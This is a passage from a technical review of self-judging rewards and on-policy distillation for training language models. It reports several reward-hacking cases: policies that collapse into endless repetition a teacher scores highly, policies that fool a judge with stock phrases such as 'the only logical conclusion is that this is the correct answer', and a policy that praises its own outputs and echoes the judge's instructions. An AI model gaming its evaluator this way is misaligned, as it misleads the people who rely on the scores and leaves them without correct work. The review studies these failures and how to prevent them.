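Chu and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each training pair was better. It agreed with the role-based labels 88% of the time in the first iteration and about 66% later. Its agreement with the labels based on smaller steps started at only 21%, didn't exceed 50% until the fourth iteration, and then reached roughly 70% to 80%. If Claude was right, most of these labels initially taught the judge to prefer the worse answer. The full system still improved throughout, probably because the role-based pairs were more reliable early on. A rule that labels answers by how they were made doesn't depend on the judge's scores, but someone still has to check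 whether the rule is right for the current solver.

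## Does a stronger external teacher do better?

An external teacher scores every token of an answer, whereas a separate judge, however capable, gives the whole answer one score. The teacher can also supply knowledge that no copy of the policy has. Published runs with external teachers show large gains for little compute. But a model with a higher benchmark score isn't necessarily a good teacher, and training with some teachers has caused policies to repeat themselves endlessly.

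### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains one model to match the token probabilities of another. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers and the policy (which this literature calls the student) learns to reproduce them. The policy then never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's texts don't contain them. *On-policy distillation* has the policy write the answers instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical guide that the AI company published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

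1. The policy writes an answer and records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The log-ratio of the two probabilities becomes the token's reward.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

For the policy's token $y_t$, the reward is

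$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The average of this reward over tokens sampled from the policy is the negative KL divergence from the policy to the teacher, so the reward is zero once the two models agree.

Suppose the policy answers the question about primes below 30 by listing them and counting the list. Three of its tokens might score as follows (the probabilities are invented):

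| Token | Policy's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1", the first number listed | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| "2", the next number listed | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.18 |
| "11", the final count | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The teacher's penalty falls on the token where the mistake occurred. A checking program or a judge that rejected this answer would give all three tokens the same negative advantage under GRPO, including the correct "2". But the program or judge would detect that 11 is wrong, while the teacher's reward for that token is zero. Once the list contains an extra number, 11 is the natural count, so the teacher also gives it a high probability.

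Thinking Machines Lab found this pattern in a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy treated the question as plain arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher, which could solve the problem, penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer.

### Ability or information

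A self-teacher uses the same kind of log-ratio, but its advantage over the policy comes from its prompt. Robert and Qader (2026) describe the self-teacher in *One Symptom, Three Levers* as "no stronger than the student, only better informed." An external teacher usually sees the same prompt as the policy, so its advantage has to come from what it learned in training. In the primes example, both teachers give "1" a low probability, the self-teacher because its prompt contains the solution and the external teacher because it has learned that 1 isn't a prime.

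That knowledge lets an external teacher correct errors that self-referential rewards reinforce. In the earlier three-answer example, rewarding the policy's own log-probabilities cut the probability of the right answer, 10, from 0.3 to 0.017. If a teacher gives 10 a probability of 0.8 and the policy learns to match it, the policy will also give 10 a probability of 0.8, whatever probability it started with. If the teacher also makes the mistake of counting 1 as a prime, the policy will learn that mistake.

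Some differences between the models are in wording rather than correctness. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher assigns a higher probability to "four" than to "4" and to "therefore" than to "so". The log-ratio does not distinguish these differences from corrections to the reasoning.

### What the method gains and what it costs

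Thinking Machines Lab's guide reprints the following figures from the Qwen3 technical report, which compared ways of continuing to train a model after off-policy distillation. The two tests cover mathematics (AIME 2024) and science (GPQA Diamond):

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
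| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours don't include the compute used to create the teacher, so the saving applies only to someone who already has one.

Thinking Machines Lab then tried a similar recipe, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab extrapolated that off-policy training would have needed about two million prompts to reach the same score. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute if the training answers already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them. The calculation assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. That teacher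 was the same size as the policy but better trained.

In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and used the result to teach the original base model. The base model matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. It nearly matched it even when all the training answers were attempts at one calculus problem (20 steps of 256 answers each). A single problem can't convey much mathematical knowledge, so the base model was probably learning to use a way of reasoning it was already capable of.

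A frozen older copy of the policy can also be the stronger teacher for a skill that later training has weakened. After fine-tuning on internal company documents, Qwen3-8B answered 36% of questions about them correctly, up from 18%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised that score back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

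A self-teacher avoids the need to run a larger model, but scoring still takes compute. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for a GRPO step at an equal budget. Self-distillation can still finish sooner because it needs fewer steps.

### Comparing the two kinds of teacher

Few experiments seem to train the same policy on the same task with each kind of teacher. The closest comparison comes from Armandpour and colleagues, who measured the direction of the updates without training on them. Their policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, tested on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

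At points where the policy's answers branched, they sampled up to 100 continuations of each important next token and counted how many reached the right answer. This gives an ideal update for the point. If $p_j$ is the policy's probability for token $j$, $s_j$ the success rate after that token and $\bar{s}$ the average success rate under the policy, then the token's score before conversion to a probability should change in proportion to

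$$p_j\,(s_j - \bar{s})$$

The measure of a teacher is the cosine between this ideal update and the update that distillation would make. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they are opposed. These are the averages, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.02 to ±0.04:

| Teacher | 0.6B policy, BoolQ | 0.6B policy, MMLU | 1.7B policy, BoolQ | 1.7B policy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
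| Self-teacher with a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Self-teacher with a summary of one | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Self-teacher with a 32B model's solution | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

For the smaller policy, these self-teachers scored at least twice as high as the larger models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B came first on BoolQ by 0.003, well within the margin of error. The order reversed when the researchers gave more weight to points where the choice of token mattered more. The 14-billion-parameter teacher was never clearly better than the 4-billion one.

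Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a small policy can't make use of guidance from a model that reasons very differently. The difference in prompts could also explain the result. The self-teachers were given a correct solution while the larger models saw only the question, so the experiment compared extra information with greater ability. A larger model given the same solution would be a fairer comparison, but it wasn't among the eight teachers tested.

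All the averages are also close to zero. At a branch with only two options, the cosine is nearly always close to 1 or −1. If every branch were like that, the smaller policy's overall average of 0.027 on BoolQ would mean that the update pointed the right way about 51% of the time. Training can still work, because many small updates add up and the irrelevant ones partly cancel. Guidance was better on answers that ended up wrong (average 0.044) than on answers that ended up right (0.011).

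A teacher is therefore least useful where the policy is already succeeding. It can even do harm there, because it may give a low probability to a valid solution that differs from its own. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting the teacher's tokens by how much they raise the current policy's chance of success, and reports improvements over ordinary distillation with both external teachers and self-teachers.

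### When a better model is a worse teacher

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested what makes a teacher suitable. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly comparable mathematics scores: the standard Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and a base model trained with GRPO. The GRPO-trained teacher consistently produced a better policy. From the start, its most likely next tokens overlapped more with the policy's. With the other teacher, the overlap caught up later in training, but the policy's accuracy stayed lower.

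Similarity to the policy isn't enough to make a teacher useful. Li and colleagues also compared larger teachers from the policy's own training pipeline with versions of those teachers that had received further reinforcement learning. The original teachers improved the policy little, even though they scored higher than it did. The further-trained teachers helped much more, and the policy closed a larger share of the gap between its scores and theirs. The policy may have little to learn from a larger model trained on the same data with the same recipe.

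Their most surprising experiment started with JustRL-1.5B, a small reasoning model that owed its ability to reinforcement learning. When the teacher was the model's own version from before that training, the policy lost all its gains, as expected from matching a weaker model. But the policy fell to almost the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the earlier version, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

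Li and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers a way of reasoning, whatever the teacher's test scores. The two teachers preferred nearly the same tokens in the policy's texts. The larger teacher presumably had additional abilities that improved its own answers, but a small policy doesn't acquire them by adopting the teacher's token preferences.

### Gains and collapse

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, examined what happens inside a successful run and a failed one. In the successful run, JustRL-1.5B taught the model from which reinforcement learning had produced it. In the failed run, which reproduced a case reported by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each run lasted 100 rounds of 256 answers, with a weak KL penalty towards the starting policy. These are the results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

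| Run and model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Answers cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL run: teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| JustRL run: policy before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| JustRL run: policy after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B run: teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B run: policy before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
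| Qwen3-4B run: policy after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first policy closed 88% of the gap to its teacher, while the second closed only 27%. Nearly all of the second policy's answers continued until they hit the length limit, although its teacher's answers were short and never severely repetitive. The training loss fell smoothly in both runs, so this problem could not be detected from the loss.

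To find the cause, Cui and colleagues took answers the policies had written before any training and sorted them into ten equal groups by average reward from the teacher. With the JustRL teacher, the higher groups contained more correct answers, and the answers were closer in length to the teacher's. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the higher groups contained longer and more repetitive answers, and almost none were correct. One answer in the top group consisted of a few stray symbols followed by "T 10" 2,043 times. Another repeated the string ".slfwith" on more than 2,000 lines.

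So the reward was flawed before training began. At first only about 4% of the policy's answers were severely repetitive, but these scored well and training made them more common. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the policy got better at matching the teacher's preferences while its answers got worse.

They tested the explanation by changing which answers the teacher's scores could reinforce. One change removed answers that reached the length limit from the training loss. The policy at first behaved much as before, then recovered instead of collapsing. The other change started from a version of the policy already fine-tuned on teacher-written solutions, which rarely repeated itself, and that run never collapsed. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition problems, on which the untrained base policy scored 1.4%:

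| Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Over-long answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5% | 13.1% |

The fine-tuned policy reached 16.4% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, though part of its lead comes from starting out more capable. Without any fix, a teacher more than seven times larger added 0.3 points. Removing the over-long answers helped more with two of the three teachers, even though by the end only about a tenth of the answers were left for training.

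Small differences in this table mean little. Robert and Qader point out that each AIME contest has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than three points. They also note that the random seed used for sampling can shift a score by as much as 15 points. This noise is far too small to explain the rise in truncated answers from 4% to 99%.

Li and colleagues interpret such failures differently. They find that even an unsuccessful teacher's rewards correlate with correctness across answers, and suspect that the rewards vary too little near the policy's current behaviour to guide it. The sorted answers show that the teacher's reward favoured repetition, but they can't show which interpretation is right, because a policy with 0.2% accuracy produces hardly any correct answers for the teacher to score highly.

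### How a capable model comes to reward nonsense

Writing good text is a different task from scoring another model's text. Qwen3-4B would hardly ever write "T 10" hundreds of times, but the reward measures only how likely each token is given everything before it, and after a hundred copies of "T 10", another copy is very likely.

Suppose the policy gives the next copy a probability of 0.9 and the teacher, which is better at continuing patterns, gives it 0.99. Continuing the loop then earns a small positive reward of about 0.1. Breaking out has a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.01 under the teacher, so it earns about −2.3. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to leave a loop that the teacher would rarely have entered.

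Long loops also hide earlier mistakes when rewards are averaged over an answer. Suppose an ordinary answer has an average reward of −0.3 per token, and a looping one has 100 tokens at −0.3 followed by 8,000 near-certain tokens at −0.001. The looping answer's average is about −0.005. It is higher only because the teacher and the policy assign similar probabilities to the repeated tokens, which makes their rewards close to zero. Since most rewards in distillation are negative, that is enough to rank the answer near the top.

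Thinking Machines Lab calls the KL reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This is true of a policy that matches its teacher everywhere, which would repeat itself as rarely as the teacher does. During training, however, the policy is still far from matching the teacher, and each token's reward does not account for that token's effect on later ones. The policy can therefore learn to continue bad text as the teacher would without learning to avoid producing it.

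Repetition is only the most visible case. *RISE* (2026) notes that policies explore more varied reasoning as training progresses, much of it unlike the teacher's training data. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's reward becomes less reliable further into an answer, where the policy has written more of the context. Together, these findings suggest that an external teacher is most reliable on short answers written in a style close to its own.

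### Is the teacher's ability a ceiling?

A policy that exactly matches its teacher's probabilities will perform only as well as the teacher. In practice, the policy's starting ability may limit it more than the teacher does. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from the policy before and after the successful runs. The trained policies were right much more often. With the JustRL teacher, the success rate rose on 91% of the problems that the starting policy could already solve, by an average of about 23 percentage points across those problems. But the advantage shrank as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew.

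For each problem that only a trained policy had solved, the researchers drew another 768 answers from the starting policy and checked the reasoning by hand. They found a valid solution from the starting policy for all but one problem, and for that one the trained policy's derivation was invalid. The audit's design favours this result because only the starting policy got extra attempts, but the audit is still good evidence that distillation mainly made existing solutions more frequent.

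When the policy writes the answers, a teacher can promote a solution that the policy rarely finds, but has difficulty promoting one that it never finds. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001, the token appears in only about one in 1,000 of the answers that reach that point, however much the teacher favours it. Off-policy training avoids this limit because the teacher writes the text, which is one reason to fine-tune on a teacher's answers first. Sharpening has a similar limit, and unlike a teacher, it favours whatever the policy already prefers.

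Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, offer a way past the teacher. They show that on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and a KL anchor at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for any choice of the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Multiplying that reward by a factor $\lambda$ changes the best policy to

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y) + (\lambda - 1)\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \text{constant}$$

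With $\lambda$ above 1, the policy moves past the teacher, further away from the reference. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the base model, which is the reference here, gives the first a probability of 0.3 while the teacher gives it 0.6. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the target probability for that token is about 0.67.

Yang and colleagues applied this to teachers they made by training copies of the policy with reinforcement learning, each in a separate subject. Distilling all the teachers back into the original model produced a single policy that beat every teacher on average across mathematics and coding tests. So a student can outperform its teachers, at least when they started as copies of the student. With a larger, separate teacher, the method improved on ordinary distillation, and it worked better still when the reference was the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning.

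The formula applies equally to what the teacher learned correctly and what it learned wrongly. If reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of a mistake from 0.3 to 0.6, the policy's target for that mistake is also 0.67.

Ordinary distillation also passes on errors. If the teacher gives the wrong "1" in the list of primes a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.6, the policy receives a reward of +0.41 for writing it. If both give it the same probability, the reward is zero and the mistake remains. *ErrOPD* (2026), which studies when teacher errors transfer, argues that decisions the policy rarely makes should transfer slowly. If so, the errors that spread fastest are those the policy already partly shares, and a teacher from a closely related model is less of a safeguard than its compatibility suggests.

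### Access, and models with no superior

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the policy wrote. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide these, and probabilities can't be compared directly between models that divide text into different tokens. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by asking the external teacher only for a written solution. A copy of the policy is given that solution and acts as the self-teacher, so all the token probabilities come from the policy and its copy. They report that this works better than methods designed for each type of teacher, including closed models.

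This approach gives the self-teacher a stronger model's solution, so it depends on the policy being able to follow that solution. Armandpour and colleagues found that, for the smallest policy on BoolQ, a 32-billion-parameter model's solution worked about as well as the policy's own, but the larger policy did better with a summary. A full solution in the prompt may also teach the policy to stop expressing doubt, as Kim and colleagues found with self-distillation.

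The strongest models have no stronger model to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues use this to argue for self-teachers, since frontier training aims to exceed existing models. They also applied their method to individual coding problems that the base model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. It found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling, using messages from failed tests in place of a stronger teacher's feedback.

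A frontier developer can still build specialised teachers from copies of its own model, as Yang and colleagues did, or use an older version to restore a lost skill. Both options need an outside signal. The specialised copies got their advantage from reinforcement learning in their subjects, so the new knowledge came from whatever scored their answers.

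## How much outside truth does a self-judging model need?

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so it is useful to know how few a self-judging model needs. In one experiment, showing the judge the correct answers to 1% of the training questions prevented most of a collapse. Other methods need a correct answer or a check for every question, but they use it in different ways.

### Rewarding the probability of "Yes"

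Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, have a judge read the policy's answer and then put a general question to it, such as "Is the answer correct?" They call this a *meta-question*, because the same wording fits every problem in a dataset. The judge doesn't write a verdict. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes", and the method can combine several judges and questions:

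$$r(x,y) = \sum_j v_j \sum_k w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

Here $p_{j,k}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives to the desired reply to question $k$, and the researchers choose the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$. With one judge and one question, a "Yes" probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. As in GRPO, the method subtracts the group's average reward, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

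In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the current policy judging its own answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Across six runs, it stayed close to that of a policy trained with correct answers.

Much of this gain may have come from formatting. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) reports that the same base model already solves 62.6% of MATH500, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. In the GSM8K experiment, an answer counted only if the policy put it in a box, and the judge's prompt included the boxed answer. A judge that isn't very good at mathematics can probably still teach a policy to box its answers.

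A frozen copy of the policy worked about as well as a live judge. The judge's model family mattered less than the choice of policy, but with SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 as frozen judges, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

### The collapse, and the 1% that nearly prevented it

Rentschler and Roberts then continued the self-judged run long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy replaced its reasoning with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever a question suggests.

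A panel of four judges, made up of the live policy and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models, didn't prevent the collapse. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes", which is fairly strict because a single judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01 lowers an answer's reward by about 1.15 points. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but the policy still found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Zhou's panel of three model families failed in a similar way.

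Showing the judge the correct answer on a small share of the training questions helped. The judge still answered the same meta-question, and the policy never saw the correct answer. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run with correct answers on 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly with 1%, which is about one prompt in each update's batch of 96.

### Why so little truth might be enough

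Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. That may be part of it, but the model is trained only on the policy's answers, not the judge's verdicts, so training can affect the judge only through their shared weights. A simpler explanation is that a shortcut loses far more reward on a checked question than it gains on an unchecked one.

Suppose the policy can either solve a problem properly or write a wrong answer with a persuasive stock phrase (the probabilities are invented). Without the correct answer, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for the proper solution and 0.99 for the stock phrase, so the phrase gains $\log(0.99/0.90)$, or about 0.095. When the judge can see the correct answer, the probabilities are 0.99 for the proper solution and 0.001 for the phrase, so the phrase loses about 6.9. On average, the phrase then earns:

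| Questions with a known answer | Average advantage of the stock phrase |
|---|---|
| None | +0.095 |
| 1% | +0.025 |
| 10% | −0.60 |

Checking 1% of the questions removes about three-quarters of the incentive, and checking more than about 1.4% reverses it. This fits the slight decline at 1% and the stability at 10%, though the threshold would change with different numbers.

If the reward were the probability itself instead of its logarithm, the threshold would be about 8%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, could remove the benefit altogether. When the stock phrase is the only difference between the answers in a group, this division makes a gap of 0.095 count as much as a gap of 6.9, so about half of the questions would need known answers. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

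The policy must also be unable to distinguish questions that come with a known answer from those that don't. If all the questions with known answers were arithmetic problems, the policy could learn to solve those properly and use stock phrases on everything else.

### Why this result can't settle the question

The experiment used one 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it learned to solve more than 90% of the time. This high accuracy helps the known answers discourage stock phrases, because a stock phrase loses reward on a checked question only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

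We can add this to the example by assuming the judge gives honest wrong answers a "Yes" probability of 0.5 when it isn't shown the correct answer, and 0.001 when it is. The threshold is then about 2.4% of the questions for a policy that is right 90% of the time, and about 29% for one that is right 20% of the time. Hard tasks may therefore need much more outside truth than school mathematics does.

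The answers in GSM8K are also whole numbers, so a judge that has the right one can easily check whether the policy's answer matches. The slight decline at 1% may only be a slower collapse, since the stock phrase in the example keeps a small advantage.

Researchers could instead use the same few answers to decide when to stop training, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. This is simpler, but it gives up whatever the policy might have learned later.

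Knowing the correct answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In another of Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, the prompt included the correct answer to each question during training and a random answer during testing. Policies rewarded using the correct answers, or using the self-judging question "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained. A third policy was trained with a question about whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one, and it reached over 80% accuracy despite the random answers. In this experiment, self-judging with a better question worked better than a reward based on outside truth about the final answer.

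### Training the judge with a checker

Another option is to use outside truth to improve the judge. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, do this while the policy trains on mathematics problems with stored answers. Once the policy has finished a solution, the method reads the probability it gives to a special token $z$ that ordinary text never contains, and turns this into a score:

$$r_s = \beta_v\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y) - c\big)$$

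The constant $c$ is the log-probability that the starting model typically gives to this token, about −23 for the Qwen models, and $\beta_v$ is 0.1. A checking program compares each solution with the stored answer, and training pushes the score towards 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The token's probability therefore rises to about two in a million after a right solution and stays near one in ten billion after a wrong one. The policy will almost never write the token, but its probability indicates the verdict and takes one extra token of computation.

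Yang and colleagues measured judging with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. These are averages over mathematics tests, with each model judging its own solutions:

| Starting model | Before training | After GRPO | After LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 15.7 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 32.9 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 43.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

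Learning to solve problems didn't reliably teach the models to judge their solutions, even though GRPO used the same checker. A separate 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0 at judging the Qwen2.5 policy's solutions, hardly better than the policy itself.

The self-scores did little for training, however. In the later part of each run, they made up a tenth of the advantage and the checker supplied the rest. Including them raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points compared with training the judge but leaving its scores out.

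A judge with an F1 score of 80% may also be less useful than it sounds when it is the only source of reward. Suppose it correctly judges 80% of the right solutions and 80% of the wrong ones, and the policy solves 20% of the problems. It then accepts right solutions that make up 16% of the total and wrong solutions that make up another 16%, so half of the solutions it rewards are wrong.

Researchers hope such a judge could learn on checkable tasks and then grade open ones. LaSeR doesn't test this directly, but its results outside mathematics are discouraging. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general reasoning questions, the F1 score reached only 65% to 70%, and adding the self-scores to the reward made the policy worse, so they left the scores out. They suggest that the model was weaker in these subjects and that the checker, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, made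 too many mistakes. The self-scores still helped when the researchers used them to weight votes between finished answers. This is a safer use for a noisy judge because it doesn't train the policy to exploit the judge's errors.

### Mixing rules with a judge's opinion

A program can check only part of some outputs. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict what a computer system would return after an action, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. A language-model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average is multiplied by five. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25 points. The final reward weights the judge's score and the program's score 9 to 1.

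During training, the policy learned to praise itself in its predictions, for example by writing that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge seems to have been a separate model, so this isn't strictly self-reward, but a policy that judges itself could learn to do the same.

The Qwen Team used the program's score as an anchor against this behaviour. If the two scores form a weighted average, failing the program's check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average by one point on the 5-point scale adds 4.5. Flattery that impresses the judge can therefore outweigh a factual failure. Adding praise without changing the part that the program checks doesn't lower the program's score.

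The other two safeguards address this more directly. The judge's instructions require an exact match wherever the real output is predictable, as with the contents of a file, so praise earns nothing there. The software also removes the policy's reasoning before the judge sees the prediction. Since the Qwen Team used all three safeguards, we can't tell how much the 10% share for rules contributed.

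Two failed alternatives show that the form of the comparison matters too. In one, the judge saw the real output and chose whether the current policy's prediction or the starting model's was closer to it. Training was slow because the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real system, and training barely improved the policy. Even predictions nearly identical to the real output often failed this test.

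### Scoring an answer by a known answer

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), the method of Xiao and colleagues, uses a reference answer for every question. Its purpose is to recognise correct answers in a different wording, which a program that looks for an exact match would reject. The policy writes $M$ solutions $s_1,\dots,s_M$ to question $q$, and the reward for a final answer $a$ with reference answer $a^*$ is

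$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j,q)\;\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j,q)}$$

An answer scores well if the solutions that lead to it also make the reference answer likely. Suppose the policy has written three solutions to the question about primes below 30, and gives these probabilities to the final answers (the numbers are invented):

| Final answer | After solution 1 | After solution 2 | After solution 3 | Reward |
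|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" (the reference) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| "ten" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| "11" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

An exact-match check would give "ten" nothing, while CER gives it nearly the same reward as "10".

The probabilities come from the current policy, so CER is still partly self-referential. If every solution were so vague that "10" and "11" each had a probability of 0.5, both answers would receive a reward of 0.5, and comparing them would give the policy no training signal. Wrong answers can also receive substantial rewards. In a training example with the reference answer 14, the answer 13 received 0.313, compared with 0.752 for 14 and almost nothing for 94. The formula doesn't measure numerical distance, so 13 scores well only because the policy also assigns 14 a substantial probability after the solutions that lead to 13, although Xiao and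 colleagues attribute the score to 13 being numerically close to 14.

The reference answer nevertheless limits how far the policy can inflate its reward. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER equals the probability that the policy gives exactly the reference answer. In the example, the average probability of "10" is 0.5, and the three rewards, weighted by how often each answer occurs, also average 0.5. A policy rewarded for "Yes" can get more reward without becoming more accurate, but the average CER rises only when the reference answer becomes more probable. The proof covers only this average, so an individual update can still favour a wrong answer.

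NOVER and RLP get the same protection from the outside texts that they use.

The practical gains from CER are modest. After training on 50,000 questions from subjects such as physics and finance, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.7% over six tests with CER, 47.6% with a rule-based checker and 46.5% with exact matching. After training on mathematics, where rules work well, CER and the rule-based checker were about equal (47.6% and 47.7%). In both cases, averaging the CER and rule-based rewards gave slightly better results than using either alone.

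### Reference solutions where the policy keeps failing

A full reference solution shows the policy how to reach an answer, which is most useful when none of its own attempts succeed. Das, Bhattacharya and Verma (2026), in *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization*, therefore train the policy to reproduce the reference solution with a weight that depends on its recent success on that problem:

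$$w = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tau - \hat r}{\tau},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is a running average of the policy's success rate and $\tau$ is a target rate. With a target of 0.5, the weight is 1 if the policy always fails, 0.6 if it succeeds 20% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds at least half the time.

The rest of the method resembles SDPO, but instead of keeping a lagged copy of the model, it stores some of the self-teacher's old token probabilities and trains the policy to match them later. Das and colleagues removed parts of the method from training runs with Olmo3-7B-Instruct. These are averages of the best accuracy on biology and tool-use tasks:

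| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.5% |
| Same weight for every reference solution | 62.6% |
| No training on reference solutions | 61.7% |
| No stored predictions | 60.1% |
| Neither reference solutions nor stored predictions | 54.1% |

Removing both parts lowered performance by 10.4 points, more than the combined 7.2-point drop from removing each one separately. This suggests that older predictions and outside truth can partly substitute for each other. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, though, because the self-teacher had a verified or reference solution in its prompt when it made the stored predictions.

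More reference material wasn't always better. When the self-teacher's prompt always contained the reference solution, accuracy reached only 40.5%. The full method uses one of the policy's own verified solutions if it can, and the reference solution otherwise. Das and colleagues explain that the policy's own solutions are closer to what it normally writes. Outside truth seems to have helped more when it was used to verify the policy's solutions than to replace them.

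This method doesn't reduce the number of answers needed, since a checker grades every attempt and every problem has a reference solution. But it suggests that experts could save time by writing full solutions only for problems that the policy keeps failing.

### When no answer can be checked

These methods differ in whether they can reward an answer that nobody has a way to check:

| Method | Outside truth used in training | Can it reward an uncheckable answer? |
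|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" with some known answers | Answers to 1% or 10% of the questions | Yes, but untested on such questions |
| LaSeR | A checker's result for every solution | Yes, but its scores hurt training outside mathematics |
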